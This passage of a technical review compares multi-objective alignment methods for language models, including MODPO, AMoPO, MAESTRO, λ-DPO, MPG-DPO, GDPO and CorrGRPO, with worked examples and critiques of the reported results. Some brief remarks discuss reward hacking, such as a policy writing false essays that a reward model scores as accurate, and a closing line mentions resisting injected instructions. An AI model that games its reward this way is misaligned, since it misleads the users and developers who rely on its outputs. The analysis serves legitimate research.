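$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\tfrac{1}{w_k}\Big[h(y_w) - h(y_l) - \sum_{j \neq k} w_j\big(r_j(x,y_w) - r_j(x,y_l)\big)\Big]\Big)$$

The sum is an offset equal to the winner's weighted lead on the other dimensions. It is negative when the winner on dimension $k$ is worse on the rest.

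Suppose 90% of annotators would call A more accurate than B, which implies a Bradley–Terry gap of 2.2, and the completeness reward is 2 lower for A than for B. Ordinary DPO on the accuracy labels would teach the policy to favour A by 2.2. With equal weights on the two dimensions, MODPO's loss is lowest when the policy favours A by 0.5 × 2.2 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.1. With 80% of the weight on completeness, the loss is lowest at about −1.2, so the policy learns to favour B even though most of the accuracy labels it is trained on favour A. If the completeness reward were instead 2 higher for A, the loss with equal weights would be lowest at 2.1.

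The rewards in a weighted sum need a common scale, so combining Bradley–Terry rewards for accuracy with 0-to-4 scores for completeness would require some rescaling. MODPO normally gets the other rewards from trained reward models, but its loss needs them only for the two responses in each training pair, so a developer could use the annotators' scores instead.

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, replaces most of the weights with minimum levels. The method, MOPO, maximises one objective while keeping each of the others above a threshold:

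$$\max_\pi\; J_1(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_k(\pi) \ge b_k \;\text{ for } k \ge 2$$

Here $J_k$ is the policy's average reward on objective $k$. A developer could ask for the most accurate policy whose completeness averages at least 3. A threshold that the policy already meets has no effect, while one that it would otherwise miss acts like a weight on that objective just large enough to meet the threshold. The developer doesn't have to guess that weight but needs to know which thresholds are achievable, and Agnihotri shows that the initial thresholds affect the solution. Because the threshold applies to an average, individual responses can still fall below it. A policy could average 3 on completeness by writing half its responses at 4 and half at 2.

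### Asking for a profile in the prompt

MODPO needs a separate policy for every set of weights. A single policy can serve many users if the prompt states what each one wants. *SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this with ordinary supervised training. Each training example contains a prompt $x$, a list of scores $s$ and a response that received those scores, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, s)$$

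Response A would become an example of a response with scores of (4, 2, 4), and B an example of one with scores of (1, 4, 1). Bad responses are useful here because the policy learns from them what low scores look like. After training, a user asks for the scores they want. A model trained on human scores can label more responses, so the method isn't limited to those people scored.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach in *Rewards-in-Context*, but used scores from reward models. They also gave a formula for converting a user's weights into target scores, and trained the policy for further rounds on its own better responses.

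The weakness of both methods is that the supervised loss rewards imitation without measuring whether a new response has the requested scores. If detailed responses in the training data are usually accurate, the policy can respond to a request for accuracy by adding detail.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, put scores into the prompt but trained on preferences. They used the human scores for helpfulness and correctness from HelpSteer2 and added scores for instruction-following from GPT-4o. (Their diagram of the method shows GPT-4 scoring all three dimensions, which conflicts with this description.) For each pair, they wrote one version of the prompt per dimension, $x_k$, naming the dimension and giving a score. The loss is a weighted sum over these prompts:

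$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AMoPO}} = -\sum_k \alpha_k \log \sigma\big(g_k(y_w) - g_k(y_l)\big), \qquad g_k(y) = \beta\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_k)}{|y|}$$

Dividing by the length in tokens, $|y|$, removes the need for a reference model, an idea the researchers took from an earlier method, SimPO. As written, the loss uses the same winner under every prompt. With the Suez pair, it would raise the probability of A even under the prompt about completeness, where B did better. The policy could then learn that A was incomplete only from the score in the prompt.

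AMoPO sets the weights $\alpha_k$ at random. For each dimension, it draws a number from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the probabilities the policy gives the response's tokens, then converts the numbers into weights that add up to 1. This is supposed to favour dimensions on which the policy is more confident. But the responses are identical under all three prompts, so the means are probably close. Means of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 would produce weights of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 without the random draw. Token probabilities vary much more than these means do, so the weights are probably mostly noise.

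The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 and had GPT-4o judge the models' responses on AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 instructions, and on the first version of Arena Hard. The table gives win rates. Controllable preference optimisation, an earlier method, also puts the desired level of each objective in the prompt.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | Arena Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B | Arena Hard, 14B |
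|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 66.8 |
| SimPO | 56.1 | 64.2 | 58.6 | 67.8 |
| MODPO | 52.8 | 63.4 | 55.7 | 68.8 |
| Controllable preference optimisation | 52.0 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 69.4 |
| AMoPO, equal weights | 57.6 | 65.2 | 63.6 | 72.8 |
| AMoPO, sampled weights | 58.5 | 64.4 | 63.9 | 73.4 |

SimPO is the fairest baseline because AMoPO uses nearly the same loss. With equal weights, AMoPO beat SimPO by 1.0 to 1.5 points at 7B and by 5.0 at 14B, so the dimension prompts seem to help the larger model more. Sampling the weights made little difference at these sizes, but it added about 4 points on both tests for a 32B model. The paper's headline improvement of 28.5% is relative to all its baselines, including one that won only 13.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2 at 7B.

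MODPO did no better than SimPO in three of the four columns, despite using ArmoRM to score the other dimensions. MODPO used equal weights, so other weights might have done better. The evaluation also favours AMoPO somewhat, because the same version of GPT-4o supplied the instruction-following scores and judged the final responses.

### Which weightings to train on

The prompt can contain weights, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful", instead of scores. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) combined such prompts with DPO in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*. Their method, MO-ODPO, draws a random set of weights, has the policy write two responses with those weights in the prompt, and labels the one with the higher weighted reward as the winner.

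A pair trains the policy to respond to the weights only if changing them can change the winner. The Suez pair meets this condition because B wins once completeness has more than 60% of the weight. If A were better on every dimension, it would win under any weights, and the policy could ignore the weights. Helpfulness and correctness seldom conflict in HelpSteer, so its pairs would rarely train a policy to treat those two weights differently.

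Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, had this problem when they re-implemented MO-ODPO on LLaMA-2-7B. Changing the dimension weights barely changed the results, and longer training helped only slightly. The original study got a wide range of trade-offs, but it trained a larger model for longer and updated all of its parameters, whereas Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters.

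MAESTRO uses reinforcement learning, but its main lesson applies to any policy that reads weights from the prompt. Training usually draws these weights from a fixed Dirichlet distribution, which produces shares that add up to 1. With two objectives, a setting of (5, 5) mostly produces nearly equal weights, while (0.5, 0.5) mostly produces weights that heavily favour one objective. The (5, 5) setting worked well for harmlessness and helpfulness. For humour and helpfulness, it produced a very narrow range of trade-offs, and (0.5, 0.5) produced a much wider one. A developer wouldn't know in advance which setting to use.

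MAESTRO changes the distribution during training so that it concentrates on weightings where the policy currently earns the least:

$$\max_\theta\; \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \text{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[\,w^\top r(x,y)\,\big]$$

All the rewards $r$ came from small reward models and classifiers. The method compares each reward with others in the same batch when it updates the distribution, so that an objective with numerically large rewards does not dominate the choice of weightings. The policy still trains on the original rewards.

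Lee and colleagues used prompts from a safety dataset to measure each policy's weighted reward at the weighting it handled worst. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO scored 0.760, compared with 0.407 for the best alternative, which merges separately trained policies, and 0.024 for Rewards-in-Context. For humour and helpfulness, the same three methods scored 1.084, 0.665 and −0.049. On a summarisation task, where the two rewards hardly conflicted, the merging method scored higher than MAESTRO (−0.184 against −0.282). MAESTRO took 9 GPU hours, while training a separate policy for each of 11 weightings took 102.

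Some weightings are harder to satisfy than others, so a low reward doesn't always mean that a weighting needs more training. Further training may be wasted if the policy is already close to the best possible result for that weighting.

### Profiles the policy has not seen

A common objection to putting scores or weights in the prompt is that the policy may not generalise to requests unlike those in training. Most users asking about Suez would want scores of (4, 4, 4), but the training pair contains only (4, 2, 4) and (1, 4, 1). The policy has to learn from other prompts how to combine A's accuracy with B's coverage. This is harder when dimensions are correlated. In HelpSteer2, for example, few responses score high on helpfulness and low on correctness, or the reverse.

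Weights avoid one version of the problem, in which a user asks for scores that no response could achieve, for example by requesting a complete history of the canal with the lowest possible verbosity. Every set of weights has a best response, but a policy still has to learn what the weights mean.

Lee and colleagues tested this by training a policy on one pair of objectives and changing only the prompt to ask for the other pair. As the weights changed, the trained policy's results covered a range four to five times as wide as the original model's with the same prompts. This suggests the policy had learned something general about following weights. The second pair wasn't entirely new to it, though, because both pairs included helpfulness.

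In a second test, Lee and colleagues scored each method's existing responses to the harmlessness and helpfulness prompts with reward models that no method had used in training. MAESTRO still led, but the scores for Rewards-in-Context fell sharply. They conclude that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the particular reward models used in training rather than the qualities those models were supposed to measure. If so, a policy can match the profile a user requests, according to the reward models used to train it, without giving the user the qualities they want.

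### Ranking several responses at once

UltraFeedback has four responses to each prompt, and DPO uses two at a time. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, train on all of them together. Their method, λ-DPO, gives each dimension $k$ a target distribution $p^{(k)}$ over the responses, with more probability on the better ones. It then mixes these targets using weights $\lambda_k$ and trains the policy to match the mixture:

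$$p^\lambda(y_i) = \sum_k \lambda_k\, p^{(k)}(y_i), \qquad P_\theta(y_i) = \frac{e^{h(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{h(y_j)}}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\sum_i p^\lambda(y_i) \log P_\theta(y_i)$$

This is ordinary DPO when there are two responses and the target gives the winner all the probability. Suppose we turn the Suez pair's scores into targets by taking exponentials and rescaling. A gets 95% of the probability for accuracy, 12% for completeness and 95% for concision. With equal weights, the combined target is 67% for A and 33% for B. The loss is lowest when the policy matches those figures, so B's advantage in completeness limits how strongly the policy learns to favour A, whereas ordinary DPO has no such limit.

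The study used GPT-4's scores from the UltraFeedback dataset. The paper calls one dimension fluency, although the dataset's fourth dimension is truthfulness. Sun and colleagues trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reasoning. λ-DPO's average accuracy was 1.0 to 4.8 points higher than DPO's. These benchmarks have fixed answers, so the results provide little evidence about whether users would prefer λ-DPO's responses.

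A breakdown for the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, shows where the gain came from.

| Training method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 43.69% |
| λ-DPO, helpfulness only | 45.63% |
| λ-DPO, honesty only | 45.61% |
| λ-DPO, instruction-following only | 45.78% |
| λ-DPO, "fluency" only | 45.53% |
| λ-DPO, equal weights | 46.23% |
| λ-DPO, learned weights | 46.82% |

Using any single dimension gives about three quarters of the improvement that equal weights give over DPO. Ranking four responses with graded targets therefore seems to matter more than mixing dimensions. The rest of the gain depends heavily on one benchmark with only 273 questions, where accuracy rose from about 71% to 75%. On a benchmark of school science questions, mixing lowered accuracy from about 49% to 46%.

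The learned weights are even weaker evidence. To find them, the researchers fitted a formula with 15 coefficients to five results, the benchmark averages for equal weights and for each dimension alone. They then tested the new policy on the same benchmarks. The scheme draws from ten sets of weights, which average roughly 0.20, 0.23, 0.32 and 0.25. These averages are close to equal, and the paper gives no margins of error, so a gain of 0.6 points could easily be chance.

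Sun and colleagues also claim that users can change $\lambda$ after training to get a different balance. The loss above doesn't allow this, because $\lambda$ appears in the training target but not in the policy's input. Drawing $\lambda$ at random during training doesn't help, because the loss is linear in $\lambda$, so its average over uniformly random weights is exactly the loss with equal weights. To respond to users' weights, the policy would need them in its prompt, as in MO-ODPO.

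### Choosing which pairs to label

Scores can also reduce the number of preference labels a developer needs. In online DPO, the policy keeps writing new responses, and an annotator compares two of them before each update. If the scores and the annotator's earlier choices already make the answer clear, the comparison is unnecessary. *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPG-DPO, a method based on this idea.

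Each past choice rules out some weightings of the dimensions. Choosing A over B in the Suez record, for instance, rules out any positive weights that give completeness more than 60% of the total. Suppose a new response beats another by 2 points on accuracy and 2 on concision but loses by 1 on completeness. It wins under every remaining weighting, so there is no need to ask the annotator. If it leads by only 1 point on accuracy and 1 on concision, and still loses by 1 on completeness, each response wins under some of the remaining weightings, and the annotator's answer would rule out more of them.

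MPG-DPO turns this into a procedure:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. A simple regression model predicts each response's scores from earlier ones and estimates how uncertain the predictions are.
3. The method discards any response that another confidently beats under every remaining weighting.
4. Among the rest, it picks the pair with the strongest disagreement. For each pair, it finds the weighting that most favours each response, takes the smaller of the two leads, and chooses the pair for which that number is largest.
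5. The annotator picks a winner and a scorer rates both responses. The method then updates the policy, the score predictions and the set of weightings.

Both annotators in the experiments were models. Kimi-K3 chose the winners, and Prometheus 2, a 7-billion-parameter model built for evaluation, scored correctness, completeness, clarity, conciseness and reasoning quality from 1 to 5.

Zhang and colleagues compared MPG-DPO with three other ways of using the same scores to choose pairs. One picks the pair with the largest predicted difference in overall reward, and another picks the pair whose dimension scores are most uncertain. The third fits weights to past choices with a Bradley–Terry model and picks the pair expected to give the most information about those weights. All four methods used the same prompts, initial labels, scoring budget, preference budget and DPO settings. The IMDB column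 shows the average reward for writing film reviews with positive sentiment, and the TL;DR column shows wins against human summaries of Reddit posts. The other two columns show win rates on general instructions, with AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length.

| Policy and rule for choosing pairs | IMDB | TL;DR | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, largest reward difference | 81.7 | 63.48% | 58.67% | 54.74% |
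| Qwen2.5-7B, most uncertain scores | 81.9 | 63.87% | 59.02% | 54.82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, most informative about weights | 82.1 | 64.11% | 59.21% | 54.98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MPG-DPO | 83.2 | 65.31% | 60.71% | 56.04% |
| Mistral-7B, largest reward difference | 77.6 | 61.83% | 56.79% | 53.14% |
| Mistral-7B, most uncertain scores | 77.7 | 61.97% | 57.01% | 53.31% |
| Mistral-7B, most informative about weights | 78.3 | 62.26% | 57.11% | 53.51% |
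| Mistral-7B, MPG-DPO | 79.9 | 63.63% | 58.28% | 54.52% |

MPG-DPO led the next best method by 1.0 to 1.6 points in every column. Across three training runs, standard deviations were about 0.2 to 0.3 points for the win rates and 0.5 to 0.6 for IMDB, so the differences are small but consistent. The other three methods also ranked in the same order throughout. Pairs with a large predicted difference are easy to compare, so the policy seldom learns much from the answer.

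Online DPO without dimension scores did about as well as choosing pairs with the largest reward difference. With Qwen, it scored 81.6, 63.38%, 59.03% and 54.68% on the same tests. So dimension scores can add nothing if a developer uses them badly. MPG-DPO beat plain online DPO by about as much as it beat choosing pairs with the largest reward difference, but the comparison with online DPO is less controlled because MPG-DPO started with some preference labels and the paper doesn't say that online DPO had them too.

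MPG-DPO lost most of its advantage when either of its main steps was removed. On AlpacaEval 2 with Qwen, the full method reached 60.71%. It fell to 58.88% when it kept beaten responses, and to 59.02% when it discarded them but chose the final pair at random from those left. It reached 59.23% when it did not learn from the annotator's past choices and discarded a response only if another beat it on every dimension, so those past choices mattered as well as the scores.

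Better scores also raised the Arena Hard win rate, from 56.04% to 58.13%, when Zhang and colleagues replaced Prometheus 2 with the much larger Kimi-K2.6. However, Kimi-K2.6 belongs to the same model family as the annotator, and Kimi-K3 also wrote the scoring instructions. Some of the gain may come from preferences that the models share but a human annotator wouldn't.

Although the paper's title refers to personalisation, the experiments used three models in place of individual users. Each model acted as the annotator in training and then as the judge. MPG-DPO had the highest average with all three, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash its lead over the best alternative was only 0.1 to 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. Under the assumptions of the paper's theorem, the share of comparisons that include an already beaten response goes to zero as training continues. Here "beaten" means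 beaten under the weightings the method has kept, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that these match what the annotator wants.

In MPG-DPO, annotators judge which response is better overall. With several dimensions, a developer can also choose which dimension to ask about. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) treats every combination of a pair and a dimension as a separate question. Its method, OGC-DPO, prioritises questions where the policy probably disagrees with the annotator and where the update would differ from earlier ones for that dimension. If the policy gives response A an 80% chance of winning, and the method estimates that chance at 90% on accuracy but only 20% on completeness, it favours the question about completeness.

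In each test, all methods had 1,800 labels from an automated annotator. Choosing questions this way helped most with two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. With Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the reward on the worse objective from 3.79 with random questions to 7.66, and the average over both objectives from 8.27 to 8.71. With the five HelpSteer dimensions, the average reward rose only from 69.38 to 69.67, and the other two policies gained about 0.1. Small gains make sense here, since it hardly matters whether the method asks about helpfulness or correctness.

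## Reinforcement learning with several rewards at once

GRPO uses one advantage per response, even when each response has scores on several dimensions. The simplest way to combine the scores is to add them up and run GRPO on the totals. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) showed that this discards information about how much better one response is than another, and proposed normalising each reward separately before adding. This usually worked better in the paper's tests, especially when an easy reward such as brevity counted only for correct answers. Other groups have had mixed results, and most of the rewards in these studies were checks that a program can run, not human judgments of quality.

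### What adding the rewards first throws away

Suppose the policy writes $G$ responses to a prompt and response $j$ gets reward $r_k^{(j)}$ on dimension $k$. Summed GRPO computes

$$R^{(j)} = \sum_k r_k^{(j)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \frac{R^{(j)} - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover the $G$ responses to that prompt.

When rewards are summed before normalization, a response that earns two points can get the same advantage as one that earns only one. For example, two responses about the Suez Canal can each earn one point for the right year and one for staying under a word limit. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one point, the totals are 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.707, and the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the better response earns both points, the totals are 0 and 2. The gap and the standard deviation both double, so the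 advantages are still −0.707 and 0.707.

With two responses, the standard deviation is proportional to the gap between their totals, so GRPO keeps only which total was higher, the same information as a pairwise label. Larger groups preserve the relative spacing of the totals but not their scale, so totals of (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2, 2) give identical advantages.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. The advantages are then ±0.5 for totals of 0 and 1, and ±1 for totals of 0 and 2, so the two cases in this example no longer get the same advantages. But this approach failed badly in Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, described below.

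### Normalising each reward separately

GDPO, which stands for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, changes the order of the steps. It normalises each reward within the group, adds the results using the developer's weights $w_k$, then normalises again over the whole training batch, which contains many prompts:

$$A_k^{(j)} = \frac{r_k^{(j)} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}, \qquad A^{(j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(j)} = \frac{A^{(j)} - \text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A) + \epsilon}$$

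The table shows the advantages for two responses and two binary rewards with equal weights, before GDPO's batch step.

| What the two responses earn | Summed GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing and one reward | ±0.707 | ±0.5 | ±0.707 |
| Nothing and both rewards | ±0.707 | ±1 | ±1.414 |
| One reward and both rewards | ±0.707 | ±0.5 | ±0.707 |
| One reward each, but different ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |

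The batch step divides every advantage in the batch by the same number, so a win on both rewards still counts twice as much as a win on one. It is meant to stop the updates from growing as a developer adds rewards. When Liu and colleagues left it out, training sometimes failed to converge.

The first test of GDPO was on tool calling, where a model has to choose the right function and fill in its inputs. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the call was correct, and another, 0 or 1, checked its format. Averaged over five training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, compared with 30.2% for summed GRPO, and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 76.3%. With the 3B model, accuracy was 40.9% for GDPO and 39.2% for summed GRPO. GRPO without the division reached 29.3% accuracy at 1.5B but 0% correct formatting.

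The correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, so it can dominate a plain sum of the two. GDPO removes that difference in scale. Some of its advantage on this task may therefore come from rebalancing the rewards, which a developer could also do by dividing the correctness reward by six.

The maths experiment used two binary rewards, one for a correct answer and one for using no more than 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition, followed by the share of answers over the limit.

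| Model | Before training | Summed GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 91.5% | 23.1% / 10.8% | 29.4% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 85.6% | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.7% / 71.3% | 54.6% / 2.5% | 56.9% / 0.1% |

GDPO made answers much shorter while losing less accuracy than GRPO, but all three models were still less accurate on AIME than before training. Across five maths tests and three models, GDPO always produced fewer answers over the length limit than GRPO. It was more accurate in ten of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and tied in one.

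In coding tasks with rewards for passing tests and for brevity, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's on four benchmarks. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the two methods' pass rates were nearly equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and more of its responses stayed within the length limit.

### How GDPO changes the weights

For any one prompt, GDPO still uses a weighted sum of the rewards. Writing $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ for the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group, the advantage before the batch step is

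$$A^{(j)} = \sum_k \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\big(r_k^{(j)} - \mu_k\big)$$

GDPO divides the developer's weight for each dimension by how much that dimension varied among the responses. It still combines the dimensions into one advantage, so a gain on one can cancel a loss on another. If only one response has the right year and only the other meets the word limit, both advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

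Liu and colleagues suggest that larger groups avoid this. Their example has three responses with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one dimension and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each response's total is 1. But the formula turns these rewards into (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which also cancel. Two equally weighted rewards always cancel when every response has the same total, regardless of group size.

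GDPO can also discard the size of the gap between two responses' scores, which is among the most useful things that dimension scores add to a choice. In the Suez record, response A led by 3 points on accuracy and concision, and B led by 2 on completeness. With only these two responses in the group, each dimension contributes 0.707 to its winner whether the lead is 3 points or a tenth of a point, so GDPO would only count the dimensions each response won.

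In larger groups, noise is the bigger danger. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that we can adapt to four answers about the canal. Suppose a judge scores their fluency as 0.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95, and these small differences are meaningless. Only the first answer has the right year, so the accuracy scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
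| Fluency, normalised | −1.41 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy, normalised | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| GDPO total | 0.32 | 0.84 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The plain totals are 1.90, 1.00, 0.95 and 0.95, so summed GRPO would encourage the correct answer most, while GDPO would give the largest advantage to an answer with the wrong year. (He and colleagues divide by the number of responses when computing the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues divide by one less, which would shrink every advantage here by 13% without changing the order.) HelpSteer2's noisy and nearly uniform coherence scores look vulnerable to this problem.

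### Other groups' comparisons

Several groups have compared GDPO with summed GRPO while testing their own methods. He and colleagues did so on tool calling, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) on coding, and *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) on science questions and a mix of helpfulness and safety. The models below are versions of Qwen2.5 unless stated otherwise.

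| Test | Summed GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B (He and colleagues) | 32.6% | 33.8% |
| Tool calling, 3B (He and colleagues) | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Coding, 1.5B (Hu and colleagues) | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| Coding, 7B (Hu and colleagues) | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Science questions, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B (Liang and colleagues) | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Science questions, 3B (Liang and colleagues) | 68.7 | 68.0 |
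| Helpfulness and safety, 3B, Alpaca prompts (Liang and colleagues) | 3.26 | 3.20 |
| Helpfulness and safety, 3B, PKU-SafeRLHF prompts (Liang and colleagues) | 5.57 | 5.56 |

GDPO is clearly ahead in some rows and slightly behind in others. It brought no benefit in the last two rows, which are the most relevant to dimension scores because their rewards came from learned reward models with continuous outputs. However, Liang and colleagues write GDPO's final step as normalisation within each group instead of over the batch. If their code does the same, a win on one reward and a win on both would again get equal advantages in a group of two, and their comparison would understate what GDPO can do.

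GDPO can also fail badly when one reward is much easier to earn than the others. Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, used it to train a model with about 30 billion parameters on maths, with rewards for correctness, reasoning quality (scored by a judge model) and conciseness. With equal weights, the average response shrank from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy on three competitions fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. Giving correctness 25 times the weight of the other rewards raised accuracy to 70.0%.

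### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Liu and colleagues found that reducing the weight on an easy reward was an unreliable remedy. In the maths experiment, they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length. Reducing it to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-length AIME answers from DeepSeek-R1-7B by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased that share.

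Normalisation explains part of this for summed GRPO. If every answer to a problem is wrong, only the length reward varies. A weight of 0.5 makes the possible totals 0 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the 0.5, so the weight has no effect on that group. GDPO avoids this cancellation by applying its weights after normalising, yet smaller weights had little effect there too. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to difficulty, since shortening an answer is much easier than solving a competition problem. Their policies earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell.

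Gating works better. A gated reward counts only when a more important reward passes a threshold $t$:

$$\tilde{r}_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Without a gate, and with equal weights, a short wrong answer and a long correct one each earn one point, so the reward doesn't favor the correct one. With the gate, the short wrong answer earns nothing, the long correct answer earns one point, and a short correct answer earns two.

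Gating the length reward gave the 7B model these results on AIME:

| Training | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Summed GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Summed GRPO with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

GDPO with the gate was the only version to end up more accurate than the original model. The gate led to more long answers, but still far fewer than the original model wrote. It also made the weights work as expected, with the share of long answers rising steadily as the researchers lowered the weight on the gated length reward from 1 to 0.25.

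Jang and colleagues also included a baseline that rewarded reasoning quality and conciseness only when the answer was correct. With equal weights, this gated baseline improved accuracy, while GDPO, which received the ungated rewards, did not. Gating may well explain most of the difference, although the two training methods also differed in other ways.

A gate is only as reliable as the score it depends on. If a reward model predicts the accuracy of essays on the Suez Canal and the policy learns to write false essays that it scores as accurate, those essays earn the accuracy reward and also the rewards for completeness and concision that the gate should have withheld.

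### Changing the weights during training

He and colleagues try to solve the noise problem with stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW), which reduces a reward's weight once its scores stop varying much. For each reward, it calculates the coefficient of variation over the whole batch, meaning the standard deviation divided by the mean, and sets the weights in proportion:

$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k + \delta}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}$$

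Here $\sigma_k$ and $\mu_k$ are computed from the batch, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. When SAW runs on top of GDPO, it multiplies the weights by the number of rewards so that they average 1.

If the four Suez answers were the whole batch, the coefficient would be 0.037 for fluency and 1.73 for accuracy. The weights would then be 0.04 and 1.96, and the correct answer would have by far the largest advantage.

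SAW assumes that scores with a wide spread are informative, while ENCORE's entropy weights assume the opposite. Neither method checks whether the variation reflects quality, so SAW would give a large weight to a judge that scored responses at random. SAW also strongly favours rare successes. A binary reward has a coefficient of variation of about 10 if 1% of responses earn it, 1 if half do, and 0.1 if 99% do.

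A reward's scale also affects its weight. The coefficient isn't meaningful for negative rewards, so SAW first shifts them upward. A correctness reward that ranges from −3 to 3 becomes one from 0 to 6, which raises its mean and so lowers its weight. He and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and tested the method with only two rewards.

The gains were modest. On tool calling, SAW raised GDPO's accuracy from 33.8% to 34.0% at 1.5B and from 35.6% to 36.6% at 3B. It raised summed GRPO's accuracy by 1.0 point at 1.5B and 0.1 at 3B. Each result is an average of four evaluations, which doesn't show how much accuracy would vary between training runs.

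A summarisation experiment is closer to training on dimension scores. A Gemini model scored summaries of Reddit posts from 0 to 10 for quality and for conciseness. The two scores totalled 14.7 for the original 1.5B model, 18.2 with summed GRPO, 18.8 with GDPO and 19.1 with GDPO plus SAW. Adding SAW to summed GRPO also gave 18.8. The same judge provided the rewards and the final scores, so the gains could come from reward hacking. SAW added less than 3% to training time, whereas a method that compares the gradients of the rewards added about 160% to 190%.

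### Replacing covariances with correlations

CorrGRPO leaves the weights alone and changes how far each group of responses moves the policy. The standard deviation that GRPO divides by depends on how much each reward varies and how closely the rewards move together. Hu and colleagues worry that a reward with large numbers dominates this calculation, so they replace the covariances with correlations $\rho_{kl}$, which have no scale:

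$$A^{(j)} = \frac{\sum_k \big(r_k^{(j)} - \mu_k\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}} + \epsilon}$$

One example compares GRPO with CorrGRPO on four responses, each with three rewards. Two of the rewards have a correlation of 0.98. The third correlates with each of them at only 0.11 but varies far more, and its variance makes up 91% of the sum inside GRPO's square root. GRPO divides by 3.94 and CorrGRPO divides by 2.32, so every advantage in the group is 1.7 times as large under CorrGRPO.

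CorrGRPO only multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same number, so it ranks the responses exactly as summed GRPO does, and a reward with a large scale still dominates the choice of which response to encourage. CorrGRPO also fails to distinguish a total reward of 1 from a total of 2, the problem that motivated GDPO. When one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, the numerators are ±0.5 and the denominator is 1, so the advantages are ±0.5. When the better response earns both rewards, the numerators are ±1, but the rewards are perfectly correlated, so the denominator is 2 and the advantages are still ±0.5.

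The method still did well in experiments. Hu and colleagues trained coding models with seven rewards, including valid syntax, passing every test and running quickly. Average accuracy on four coding benchmarks was 0.8 to 2.6 points higher than with the better of GRPO and GDPO at every model size from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Another experiment rewarded software agents for completing the user's task and resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data. On Agent Security Bench, a combined measure of the two rose from 31.4% with GRPO to 47.9% with CorrGRPO for a 7B model, but only from 57.4% to 58.6% for an 8B model.

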